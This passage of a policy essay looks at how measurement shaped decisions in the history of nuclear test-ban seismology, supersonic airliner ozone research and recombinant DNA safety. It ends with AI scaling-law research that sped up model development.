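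The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, unadjusted for inflation. That averages about $20 million a year, close to what Berkner's panel had asked for. The $66 million also covered experimental explosions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Barth estimates that government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold.

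Some of the planned research required nuclear explosions, but both sides had stopped testing. American officials argued that chemical explosives couldn't fully replace a bomb. *The Need for Nuclear Detonations in a Seismic Research Program*, an official American paper from the period, pointed out that any still unknown sign of a nuclear blast could be discovered only by setting off nuclear blasts.

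Soviet negotiators feared that the United States would use the experiments to develop weapons. They had some grounds, because the Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also noted in *Memorandum for the Files by McCone* that Vela called for existing weapon designs, modified to produce the right yields. Eisenhower's science advisers warned him, in a paper enclosed with a *Letter From Herter to McCone*, that the explosions could damage America's standing if the talks failed. The government postponed the nuclear part of the programme indefinitely. The research required nuclear explosions, which the treaty was meant to stop, so it complicated the negotiations before its results could help them.

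### What the money built

Vela's most useful product was probably the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Until then, seismologists had worked with paper records that were rarely seen outside each institution. The new stations all used the same format, so researchers could compare signals from around the world. The network also gave geologists important evidence for plate tectonics. *Seismograph diplomacy*, a history of the network, notes that the United States presented it to host countries as basic seismology and didn't disclose its full surveillance purpose.

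Six of these stations, and one in Sweden, detected the first Soviet underground test in October 1961, and it was apparently identified as nuclear at the time. Vela's researchers also found that instruments in deep holes detected signals five to ten times better.

They also recounted Soviet earthquakes. Estimates based on records from 1932 and 1936 had suggested 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Newer data reduced this to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In August 1962, the Western negotiators said they would accept fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 a year they had proposed. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Americans lowered their demand to 8 to 10, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The crisis made both sides more flexible, so Vela deserves only part of the credit for the reduced demands.

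Some of the new results made monitoring look harder. In December 1961, the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Its signal was stronger than expected, but seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 km. No one could place a bomb that deep, so they would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. The estimate was wrong because waves travelled through the crust there at a different speed than they had assumed. They could correct for such differences only in regions where they had already made measurements.

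The first-motion method also proved unreliable, because P-waves often grow gradually out of the background, without a clear first movement up or down. Comparing surface waves with body waves, which pass through the deep Earth, worked instead. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than underground explosions with equally strong body waves, so a shallow event with strong body waves and weak surface waves was probably a bomb. In 1971 results from Nevada, earthquakes had surface waves about six times as large as those of explosions with the same body-wave magnitude, a difference of about 0.8 in surface-wave magnitude.

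In January 1959, Berkner's panel had proposed a different way of using surface waves, which it conservatively estimated would identify 25% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Researchers published strong evidence for the comparison, from more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, on 1 June 1963, six weeks before the final negotiations began.

With the worldwide network, seismologists could eventually identify events down to magnitude 4.5. They could dismiss 90% of these events as earthquakes because those were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, and classify the rest by comparing their seismic waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the network needed more stations in Europe and Asia. They estimate that the 170 posts the Geneva experts recommended, which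 were never built, would have detected signals ten times weaker than that standard required.

### The treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996

In July 1963, Khrushchev dropped his demand that a partial ban also suspend underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that summer, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for verification, because each country could detect such tests with its own equipment.

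The American military leadership agreed to support the treaty if an extensive programme of underground testing continued. The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in three decades, about one a week. The treaty steered testing underground and greatly reduced fallout, but it did not noticeably slow the development of weapons.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Barth considers this a marginal restriction. A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7, far above the 4.5 at which seismologists could already identify events, so the limits of detection can't explain why the governments chose such a high threshold.

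The treaty did require them to estimate yields, which was harder. Bombs of the same size produce stronger signals at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. Later research gave these relations between yield and body-wave magnitude, $m_b$:

$$m_b = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y \ \text{(Nevada)} \qquad m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y \ \text{(Kazakhstan)}$$

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a permitted test of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated. A poor measurement could therefore have damaged an agreement that both sides were keeping.

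The two countries observed the limit from 1977 without ratifying the treaty, and renegotiated its verification between 1982 and 1990. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, credit the negotiations with new procedures and a change in attitudes about Soviet compliance. They also think the negotiations showed how people can misuse technical arguments, in this case to keep testing going.

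In 1996, countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests. The US Senate has never ratified it, and it was still not in force in February 2026 (Richards, seminar at Princeton University, 2026). Almost every country has stopped testing anyway, with North Korea the exception.

### Did the research help or delay a ban?

Rongsong Jih of the US State Department says in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* (2024) that Vela and later Defense Department work provided the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations. His department funds such research, but the record largely supports him. Without the worldwide seismic network and the comparison of waves, the United States would have had little reason to trust a ban on underground tests.

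The other view is that demands for more research gave opponents a respectable reason to wait. In early 1959, the White House aide Bromley Smith set out one such position in *Note From Smith to Gray* (1959). It held that there was "insufficient scientific basis" for negotiating an end to underground tests, so the United States should propose a ban on tests above ground and proceed to the rest "when research is more complete". The 1963 treaty followed the first part of this plan, but a treaty banning underground tests took another 33 years.

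Up to 1963, the doubts were mostly genuine. Bethe wanted a ban and still thought the big-hole problem deserved attention. Better seismology alone was not enough to secure a comprehensive treaty. The Soviet leadership regarded inspections as espionage, the American military wanted to keep testing, and President Kennedy probably couldn't have won two-thirds of the Senate.

Weak monitoring is much harder to blame for the lack of a test ban after about 1970, because seismologists had overcome that obstacle and a ban still took more than 25 years. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia, recalled in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that he met resistance when he argued that seismology could detect tests, particularly from "exceedingly conservative people" at DARPA, the agency that had paid for Vela. State of the Planet's *What Was That Big Bang?* (2009) reported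 that opponents of ratification were still arguing that scientists couldn't reliably detect secret tests. People who opposed a ban for other reasons could always ask for a lower detection threshold or point to another way of cheating.

An earlier start might have helped, though perhaps less than it seems. Vela took most of a decade to deliver, so a programme begun in 1954 might have been ready for the 1963 talks. But seismologists needed explosions to study, and the first contained underground one took place only in 1957. Richards and Zavales find that the ability to verify a ban on underground tests improved most after 1963, when seismologists could monitor the real weapons tests that the treaty still allowed.

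In February 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75 at once and using joint research to lower the limit later, so that a ban would not have to wait for the research to finish. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research in March, but it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not agree to an inspection quota. The two sides never settled these points.

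The Americans believed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 or 20 kilotons. It later proved to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so even with the poor instruments of 1960, a ban on tests above that magnitude would have been far stricter than the 150-kiloton limit the two governments adopted in 1974. Funders of methods for verifying AI agreements could ask for a similar arrangement, in which the parties accept a limit they can already check and commit in advance to tightening it as the methods improve.

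## Supersonic aircraft and recombinant DNA in the 1970s

Project Vela funded ways to check an agreement. In the 1970s, two other groups of American scientists studied how dangerous a technology would be if widely used. Atmospheric chemists asked whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would destroy ozone, and virologists asked whether bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect animals. In both cases, public money funded most of the work, and competitors were already developing the technology.

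### The race for a faster airliner

In June 1963, President Kennedy committed the US government to paying for most of the development of a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde together, and the Soviet Union had its own project. *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the American project, describes officials who seemed to realise that the technology was premature but felt that international competition left them no choice. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market forecasts Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

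The government measured the noise hazard first. A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people hear as a sonic boom across a strip tens of miles wide, along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Afterwards, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed compensation for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

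This measurement was available seven years before Congress had to decide, but the FAA largely ignored it and kept basing many of its sales forecasts on supersonic flights over land. In 1966 an official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The test booms had averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, while Boeing's later design would have produced about 2 in level flight and 3.5 during acceleration.

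People outside the government made better use of the evidence. William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded a league against sonic booms in 1967 and sent newspapers maps of the areas the booms would affect. The FAA eventually banned airliners from making sonic booms over land.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the project in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One panel found that Concorde was a much weaker competitor than the government had feared, because of its noise, short range and high running costs. Nixon went ahead anyway so that the United States would "continue to lead the world in air transport". His administration tried to keep the reviews confidential, but a congressman obtained one that autumn. The House of Representatives approved the next round of funding by only 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it in December 1970.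 Congress ended the project in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

### How a little exhaust can destroy a lot of ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it is in the stratosphere, a layer of the atmosphere that starts between about 10 and 15 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would harm living things. Sunlight creates ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, which then attach to other oxygen molecules. Some ozone turns back into ordinary oxygen when it reacts with a single oxygen atom. By the 1960s, chemists had calculated that these reactions alone would leave three to four times as much ozone as there was, so something else had to be destroying it.

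Paul Crutzen proposed in 1970 that the missing cause was nitrogen oxides, which occur naturally in the stratosphere in tiny amounts. Jet engines also produce them, because nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine at high temperatures. In the stratosphere, nitric oxide (NO) takes an atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), which then gives the atom up:

$$\mathrm{NO + O_3 \rightarrow NO_2 + O_2}$$

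$$\mathrm{NO_2 + O \rightarrow NO + O_2}$$

Nitric oxide acts as a catalyst, meaning that it is regenerated after destroying an ozone molecule and can destroy another. At 20 km, where the American aircraft would have cruised, air mixes so slowly with the air below that exhaust stays for about two years. A few molecules of nitrogen oxides per billion molecules of air can therefore have a large effect.

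### A warning that came after the vote

Before March 1971, the debate about ozone was mostly about water vapour from jet exhaust. Russell Train, chairman of the President's Council on Environmental Quality, warned Congress in May 1970 that 500 supersonic aircraft could greatly increase the water in the stratosphere and destroy some ozone. That December, a scientist at Boeing's research laboratory published an estimate of a 3.8% ozone loss. Participants in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the fleet would add 7 to 70 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, but concluded that these "may be neglected".

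A government advisory panel met in Boulder, Colorado, on 18 and 19 March 1971. Two atmospheric scientists, Park and London, presented a calculation in which nitrogen oxides from the supersonic fleet reduced ozone by only 1.8%. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, proposed a motion that nitrogen oxides were potentially important, and the panel voted it down.

Johnston also noticed that Park and London had used a rate for one reaction that was 10,000 times too high. At that rate, nitrogen oxides would produce a great deal of ozone, which hid most of the destruction. Using the correct rate and a new laboratory measurement of another reaction, he calculated an ozone loss of 49%. The new measurement later proved badly wrong.

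In June, *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides* (Johnston, 1971) set out the argument in full. Johnston calculated that 30 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, well within the range that the earlier study had dismissed, would cut the ozone overhead by about half. He acknowledged that nitrogen oxides might turn into harmless forms faster than chemists thought, and that manufacturers might build cleaner engines. The halving also applied only where exhaust was concentrated, such as along busy routes. He estimated a global loss of between 3% and 23%, depending on how far the exhaust spread vertically.

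Johnston's warning can't have influenced the March vote, because he hadn't yet published it. It may have had a little influence in May, when the Senate refused to revive the project, because the press had a draft of his paper by then. The water vapour argument was public before the March vote, and Train's testimony made people take it more seriously. But Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, recall that the debate was mainly about economics, national priorities and the sonic boom. Johnston had more reason than most to exaggerate the role of ozone, so his account is fairly convincing. *The Supersonic Transport* also attributes the decision mainly to competing priorities for public money, with some help from expert testimony that the aircraft was barely economic.

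People later remembered the reasons for the cancellation differently. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, lists the threat to ozone first, followed by airport noise and economics.

### The research programme and its changing answers

Johnston's warning helped persuade Congress to pay for research, according to Brida's profile of him. In the autumn of 1971, the Department of Transportation set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which was due to finish by the end of 1974. It had more than 50 projects and involved about 1,000 scientists, according to *Pollution of the stratosphere*, a 1975 review.

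Scientists in the programme used balloons, aircraft and satellites to measure gases in the stratosphere, many for the first time. They found about as much natural nitrogen oxide as Crutzen had proposed. In one of their calculations, a large fleet would reduce ozone by 12% on average and by 25% in the worst-affected region. They recommended redesigning engines to emit one sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

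By then the United States had no supersonic airliner to redesign. The British and French continued with Concorde, which began passenger flights in 1976, and the Soviet aircraft carried passengers briefly. Their governments had invested too much to stop because of an American calculation. Only 13 Concordes were still in airline service in the 1990s, too few to have much effect on ozone. The fleet was small because hardly any airline wanted to buy the aircraft, so this case is weak evidence about whether competitors would have held back from a profitable one.

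The programme's most valuable result may have been its scientists' incidental discovery in 1973 that chlorine destroys ozone in a similar cycle. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland drew on some of the scientists' ideas when they warned in 1974 about chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of these chemicals.

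Estimates of the damage from aircraft kept changing. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory recalculated the effect of the same imaginary exhaust, released at 20 km, each time chemists revised their measurements:

| When Livermore made the calculation | Change in total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | A gain |
| 1981 | About 5% loss |
| 1988 | A loss about as large as in 1975 |

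The result could change from a loss to a gain because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone only at higher altitudes. Lower down, they react with methane in sunlight and produce ozone, as they do in city smog. In 1974, Johnston and a colleague calculated that the switch from producing ozone to destroying it came at about 13 km. A few years later, new laboratory measurements seemed to put that boundary above 20 km, so much of the exhaust would add ozone. Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues, at a NASA research centre, calculated that 100 aircraft would increase ozone by about 0.1% at most, and concluded that realistic fleets were no cause for concern. In 1980, chemists found that several important reactions were much faster than they had thought, which moved the calculated boundary back down and brought back the predicted loss.

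There was reason at the time to doubt the reassuring answer. Johnston (1981) pointed out in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* that the models of 1979 predicted far more nitric acid in the stratosphere than aircraft and balloons had found. But the predicted ozone loss was hard to check directly. Nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 had injected a roughly known amount of nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, and by one calculation this should have reduced ozone by 4% in 1963. Ozone varies so much naturally that nobody could find or rule out such a dip in the long record from Arosa in Switzerland. A burst of particles from the Sun in August 1972 provided a better test. Satellites recorded a large drop in ozone near the North Pole, close to what the theory predicted, but only above 35 km, far higher than the aircraft would fly.

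Johnston thought these reversals were a normal part of solving a hard problem, and he expected a firm answer within ten years. Ten years later, he trusted the models for exhaust released below 12 km or above 21 km, but not between 14 and 19 km. For flights between 15 and 18 km, a modest change in how the model mixed the air made the predicted loss 70 times larger.

So a government that asked the same question in 1972, 1975, 1979 and 1981 would have received four different answers, one with the opposite sign. More money from 1965 onwards would surely have helped, but the first credible estimate of a new hazard may be very wrong even when excellent scientists produce it. A government that acts on such an estimate should expect to change its policy later.

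### Five grams per kilogram

The research affected aircraft design much later. In the late 1980s, NASA, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas began to study a second generation of supersonic airliners. The Livermore model predicted that a fleet large enough to be profitable, using engines of the time, would destroy about 15% of the world's ozone. American manufacturers said they wouldn't build the aircraft unless someone solved the problems of ozone loss, noise, heat and cost.

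An engine's emission index is the number of grams of nitrogen oxides it produces per kilogram of fuel. Between 1971 and 1988, the index of advanced engines rose from 20–35 to 35–55 as manufacturers made them more powerful and efficient. In one set of Livermore calculations, a fleet flying at about 22 km reduced ozone by 19% with an index of 40, 9% with an index of 15, and 2.8% with an index of 5.

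Before anybody could set a target, they had to agree on what the number meant. Engines emit a mixture of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, whose molecules weigh 30 and 46 units. If an engine emits 10 grams of pure nitric oxide, the same exhaust counts as

$$10 \times \frac{46}{30} \approx 15.3\ \text{grams}$$

when engineers express it as nitrogen dioxide. Some people in the industry used one convention, some the other, and some simply added the weights of the two gases. In 1990, a NASA working group chose to express everything as nitrogen dioxide, and NASA's programme adopted an index of 5 as its goal. On that scale, Concorde's engines had an index of 18. The Livermore calculation for an index of 5 had used the other convention, under which the same exhaust would count as about 7.7, so NASA's goal was stricter than it looks beside those results.

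The target was demanding. Engineers at Pratt and Whitney thought that mixing fuel and air in a new way could reduce the index from 32 to 5. Those at General Electric hoped for 9 and warned that the mixture might ignite too early. In 1999, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* projected that engineers would probably reach the target, and that 500 to 1,000 aircraft at that level would have only a small effect on ozone.

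The scientists still hadn't settled how large the damage would be. The National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998) reports that the chairman of its review panel told Congress in 1994 that two more years would not reduce the uncertainty enough, and later work proved him right. Engineers could still use the target, because an engine that emits very little will have a small effect whether its exhaust destroys ozone or creates it. The target therefore made sense under nearly all of the successive estimates since 1972.

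NASA ended the programme in 1999 because the aircraft no longer looked like a good business, and no second-generation supersonic airliner has entered service since. The research therefore steered engine designers but not the aircraft that people fly in. Nobody found out whether a manufacturer would have kept to 5 grams if a foreign competitor had offered a cheaper, dirtier engine.

### Biologists agree to wait

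In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and then spread.

In July 1974, a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One involved genes from tumour viruses and other animal viruses, and the other would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) cites Berg's recollection that university and industrial laboratories all complied. Nobody had measured the danger, but biologists had a plausible account of how things could go wrong, and most of them agreed that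 it was worth checking.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, including five scientists from the Soviet Union. They agreed to resume most of the research with precautions matched to how dangerous each experiment seemed. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for deadly germs. For riskier experiments, biologists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

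Several things made restraint easier for the biologists than for the aircraft builders. The pause was short, and everyone's work stopped at once, so nobody fell behind. The biologists would have been the first to fall ill if the fears were correct. Anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result, and publication was the main reward for coming first. Once the guidelines were in force, the NIH could withdraw grants from those who broke them, although private companies were not legally bound.

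Vermeer contrasts this with the editing of human embryos, on which scientists also called for restraint. They had Asilomar as an example but did not secure restraint a second time. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and other researchers had known of his plans without stopping him.

### A mouse virus as the worst case

The NIH also paid for a direct test of the danger, led by two of its virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Mice were a sensitive detector because very small amounts of the virus infect them, and infected mice produce antibodies that are easy to find in their blood. The experiment was also close to the worst case people had imagined, because the bacteria would carry all the genes of a tumour virus and the mice were its natural host.

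The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this, so Rowe and Martin's team had to wait until one was ready in 1978 at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a former centre for biological weapons. The restrictions thus delayed the research that could show whether they were necessary. Vela's seismologists had faced much the same difficulty when they needed nuclear explosions but both sides had stopped testing.

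The team inserted the virus's DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then tested the animals' blood for antibodies to polyoma. In a second series of experiments, they inserted the DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They also cut the polyoma DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it alone to make sure it still worked.

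Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin published the first results in *Science* in March 1979. Bacteria with a single copy of the virus's genes infected no mice, whether the mice swallowed them or were injected with them. The DNA did infect mice after the team cut it back out, so the method could detect an infection and the DNA was not damaged.

The shape of the virus's DNA explains the difference. Polyoma's genes form a ring, and scientists have to cut the ring open to insert it into a plasmid, which breaks up the set of genes. If they insert two copies end to end, one unbroken set runs across the join, and a mouse's cells can turn it back into a ring. When the team injected mice with lambda carrying such a double copy, some became infected, but the lambda was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

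Virologists already handled polyoma in ordinary laboratories, so putting its genes into bacteria seemed to make it safer. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. The lambda result partly supports them, because it showed that a virus could reach an animal by a new route. The experiment also tested only how well a virus escapes from bacteria, not what would happen if bacteria in someone's gut began to produce a hormone.

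### Relaxing the rules

The NIH had begun to relax its guidelines before the polyoma papers appeared. A revised version took effect in January 1979, and another a year later allowed most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* at the lowest level of containment. The polyoma results helped to justify the second revision, but there were other reasons. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded in 1977 that this strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't remove, which made it less likely that a random piece of animal DNA would do anything in a bacterium. Thousands of experiments had made nobody ill, as far as anyone knew. Many scientists were also lobbying for looser rules.

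It is hard to tell how much the experiment added to all this. It was probably most useful for persuading people who were open to evidence but didn't trust the experts' general assurances. A sceptic could object that Rowe sat on the committee that advised the NIH on the guidelines, and that the NIH had an interest in letting its scientists continue their work. But he and Martin had chosen a test that could easily have gone against them. If mice had fallen ill after swallowing the bacteria, the NIH could hardly have relaxed the rules for tumour viruses.

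### The race for human insulin

While virologists waited for their laboratory, three groups competed to produce human insulin in bacteria. People with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cattle, and a reliable new source would be worth a great deal. Walter Gilbert led one team at Harvard, and another was at the University of California, San Francisco. The third was Genentech, a company founded in 1976, which worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles.

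The university teams wanted to copy the natural gene from human cells. The guidelines demanded strict containment for human DNA, partly because it might carry an unknown virus. Genentech's partners instead built the gene from chemicals. Insulin consists of two chains of 21 and 30 amino acids, and biochemists had known their order since the 1950s. The chemists used that order to work out DNA sequences that would produce each chain. DNA made from chemicals can't carry a hidden virus, so the strict rules for human genes did not apply and the team could work in an ordinary laboratory.

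In August 1978, Genentech's scientists made human insulin by joining the two chains that their bacteria had produced. The next month, Gilbert's team flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because they needed a P4 laboratory. They worked there for several weeks and later found that they had copied a rat's insulin gene because a sample was contaminated. Genentech and its partner Eli Lilly received American approval to sell human insulin in 1982.

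The rules clearly favoured the synthetic gene, but it had other advantages too. Genentech's partners didn't need scarce human tissue, and the company had already used the method in 1977 to make somatostatin, a much smaller hormone with 14 amino acids. Genentech and its partners might have won without any guidelines. The guidelines made the rival method slower and more awkward, which steered the race towards a version of the technology that avoided one of the feared dangers. They don't seem to have delayed human insulin for patients by much, if at all.

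This case is encouraging for people who want to steer a race, but it isn't evidence for measurement, because the NIH based its 1976 rules on expert guesses and the polyoma results came out after Genentech had won. The Harvard team's trip to England also shows that competitors may go abroad when they meet a local obstacle. The team had to accept the same level of containment there, but if Britain had let them work in an ordinary laboratory, the American rule would have achieved little.

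### Brakes, targets and reassurance

Measurement had different effects at different points in these two cases. The Oklahoma City test supported the ban on sonic booms over land. The ozone research gave engineers a target. The polyoma experiments gave the NIH a reason to relax restrictions it had imposed without measurements.

People acted on the polyoma results much more readily than on the noise test. Biologists, universities and companies all wanted looser rules, so they welcomed a reassuring result. The noise test threatened a project that Boeing, the FAA and two powerful senators wanted to protect, and it took a public campaign for the results to influence the decision. A funder who pays only for research should expect reassuring results to influence decisions sooner than alarming ones.

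A reassuring measurement needs to be much more reliable when it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse. The late-1970s calculations that supersonic aircraft would add ozone stood for about three years before chemists corrected them. If a government had approved a fleet of 500 aircraft because of those calculations, manufacturers and airlines would have had billions of dollars at stake by then. The NIH could have tightened its guidelines again fairly easily, since most laboratories would only have had to change their procedures.

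Rowe and Martin's method is also worth copying where possible. They built something close to the most frightening version, gave it to the most vulnerable animal and checked that their detector worked, rather than trying to estimate the average danger of thousands of different experiments. When a test like that finds little harm, the result is also evidence about many milder cases. An evaluator of AI systems can do something similar by giving a system every advantage and seeing whether it still fails to do the harmful thing. But this is convincing only if the evaluator has found the worst case, and it is better evidence of what a system can do than of what it tends to do.

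### Which cases people remember

How often measurement worked in these episodes is not a sound basis for a forecast, because nobody picked them at random. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies, which include genetic engineering and nuclear weapons, mainly because influential people already cite them in arguments about AI. That is a good reason to examine them, but people tend to cite a case because it was dramatic or because it supports what they want to do.

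Suppose governments paid for research on 100 new hazards, and the results changed an important decision in 10 cases. Historians might write about 8 of those 10, because something happened, but about only 6 of the 90 in which officials carried on as before. A reader of the histories would see a success rate of 8 in 14, or 57%, when the true rate was 10%. Histories can also undercount successes. If a hazard turns out to be small because someone measured it early and a manufacturer quietly changed a design, historians may not write about it.

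The popular versions of these cases also make measurement look more decisive than it was. Bothe's graphite measurement is remembered as a single blunder, and the debate over the supersonic airliner is remembered as being about ozone, though the chemist who raised the alarm recalled that Congress had mostly argued about other things.

A single well-documented famous case can still show that a research result can become an engine target, or that safety rules can delay the experiment that would test them. Learning how often such things happen requires a list of cases compiled without regard to their outcomes. The reports of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment provide one. The office existed from 1972 to 1995 and published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to genetic testing. A researcher could draw 50 of them at random and find out whether each was ready in time, whether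 people believed it, whether it changed a decision, and what competitors did next.

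## AI research in which measurement sped development up

Fermi's encouraging graphite measurement led American officials to put more money into a reactor. In AI, too, researchers have measured something basic and developers have learned from it where to focus their efforts. These cases are the strongest objection to funding measurement in the hope of slowing a race.

### A curve that predicts returns

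In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how language models improve as they grow. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tracked each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen.

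The loss followed power laws, meaning that each time an input grows by some factor, the loss falls by a fixed proportion:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the computation, allocated optimally. The constants come from fitting the curves to the data. Each formula holds only when the other inputs are plentiful. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times as much computation cuts it by about 11%. The gains are small, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's shape, such as its depth or width, had little effect on the loss.

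A hypothetical example shows why this was worth money. Suppose a developer is considering a training run that uses 10,000 units of computation at $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The product would be worth $16 million if the model's loss were 1.75 or less, and nothing otherwise. With only a hunch that the chance of success is 50%, the developer would expect to lose $2 million on average, so it doesn't start the run.

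Now suppose the developer first spends $11,100 on runs of 0.1, 1 and 10 units. The losses are 2.98, 2.66 and 2.37, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 11%. If the pattern continues, the large run will reach 1.68. The developer can't be sure the pattern will hold for a run a thousand times larger, but might put the chance of success at 90%. The expected result becomes a gain of $4.4 million, and the developer goes ahead.

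If the losses had levelled off instead, this developer would have stayed out, and a more optimistic one, already set on the large run, could have saved $10 million. Kaplan and colleagues could have found such a curve, but they saw no sign of levelling off. They did note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The curve predicts only the loss, so a developer who trusts it still doesn't know which useful or dangerous abilities a larger model will have.

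### Correcting the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of a larger computing budget for bigger models and only a little for more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers followed this advice and the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers kept building bigger models, but most still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

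| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Hoffmann's team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.5 times larger and uses 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's rule increases both by about 3.2 times. One of the team's three methods fitted the loss with

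$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last shrinks as it reads more. A huge model that has read little is stuck with a large last term.

The earlier result was off partly because of how Kaplan's team trained its models. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, and the loss midway through such a run is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to stop there. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

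Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla cost less to run and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The measurement therefore steered developers towards smaller models trained on more text, and it sped them up because they got a better model for the same money.

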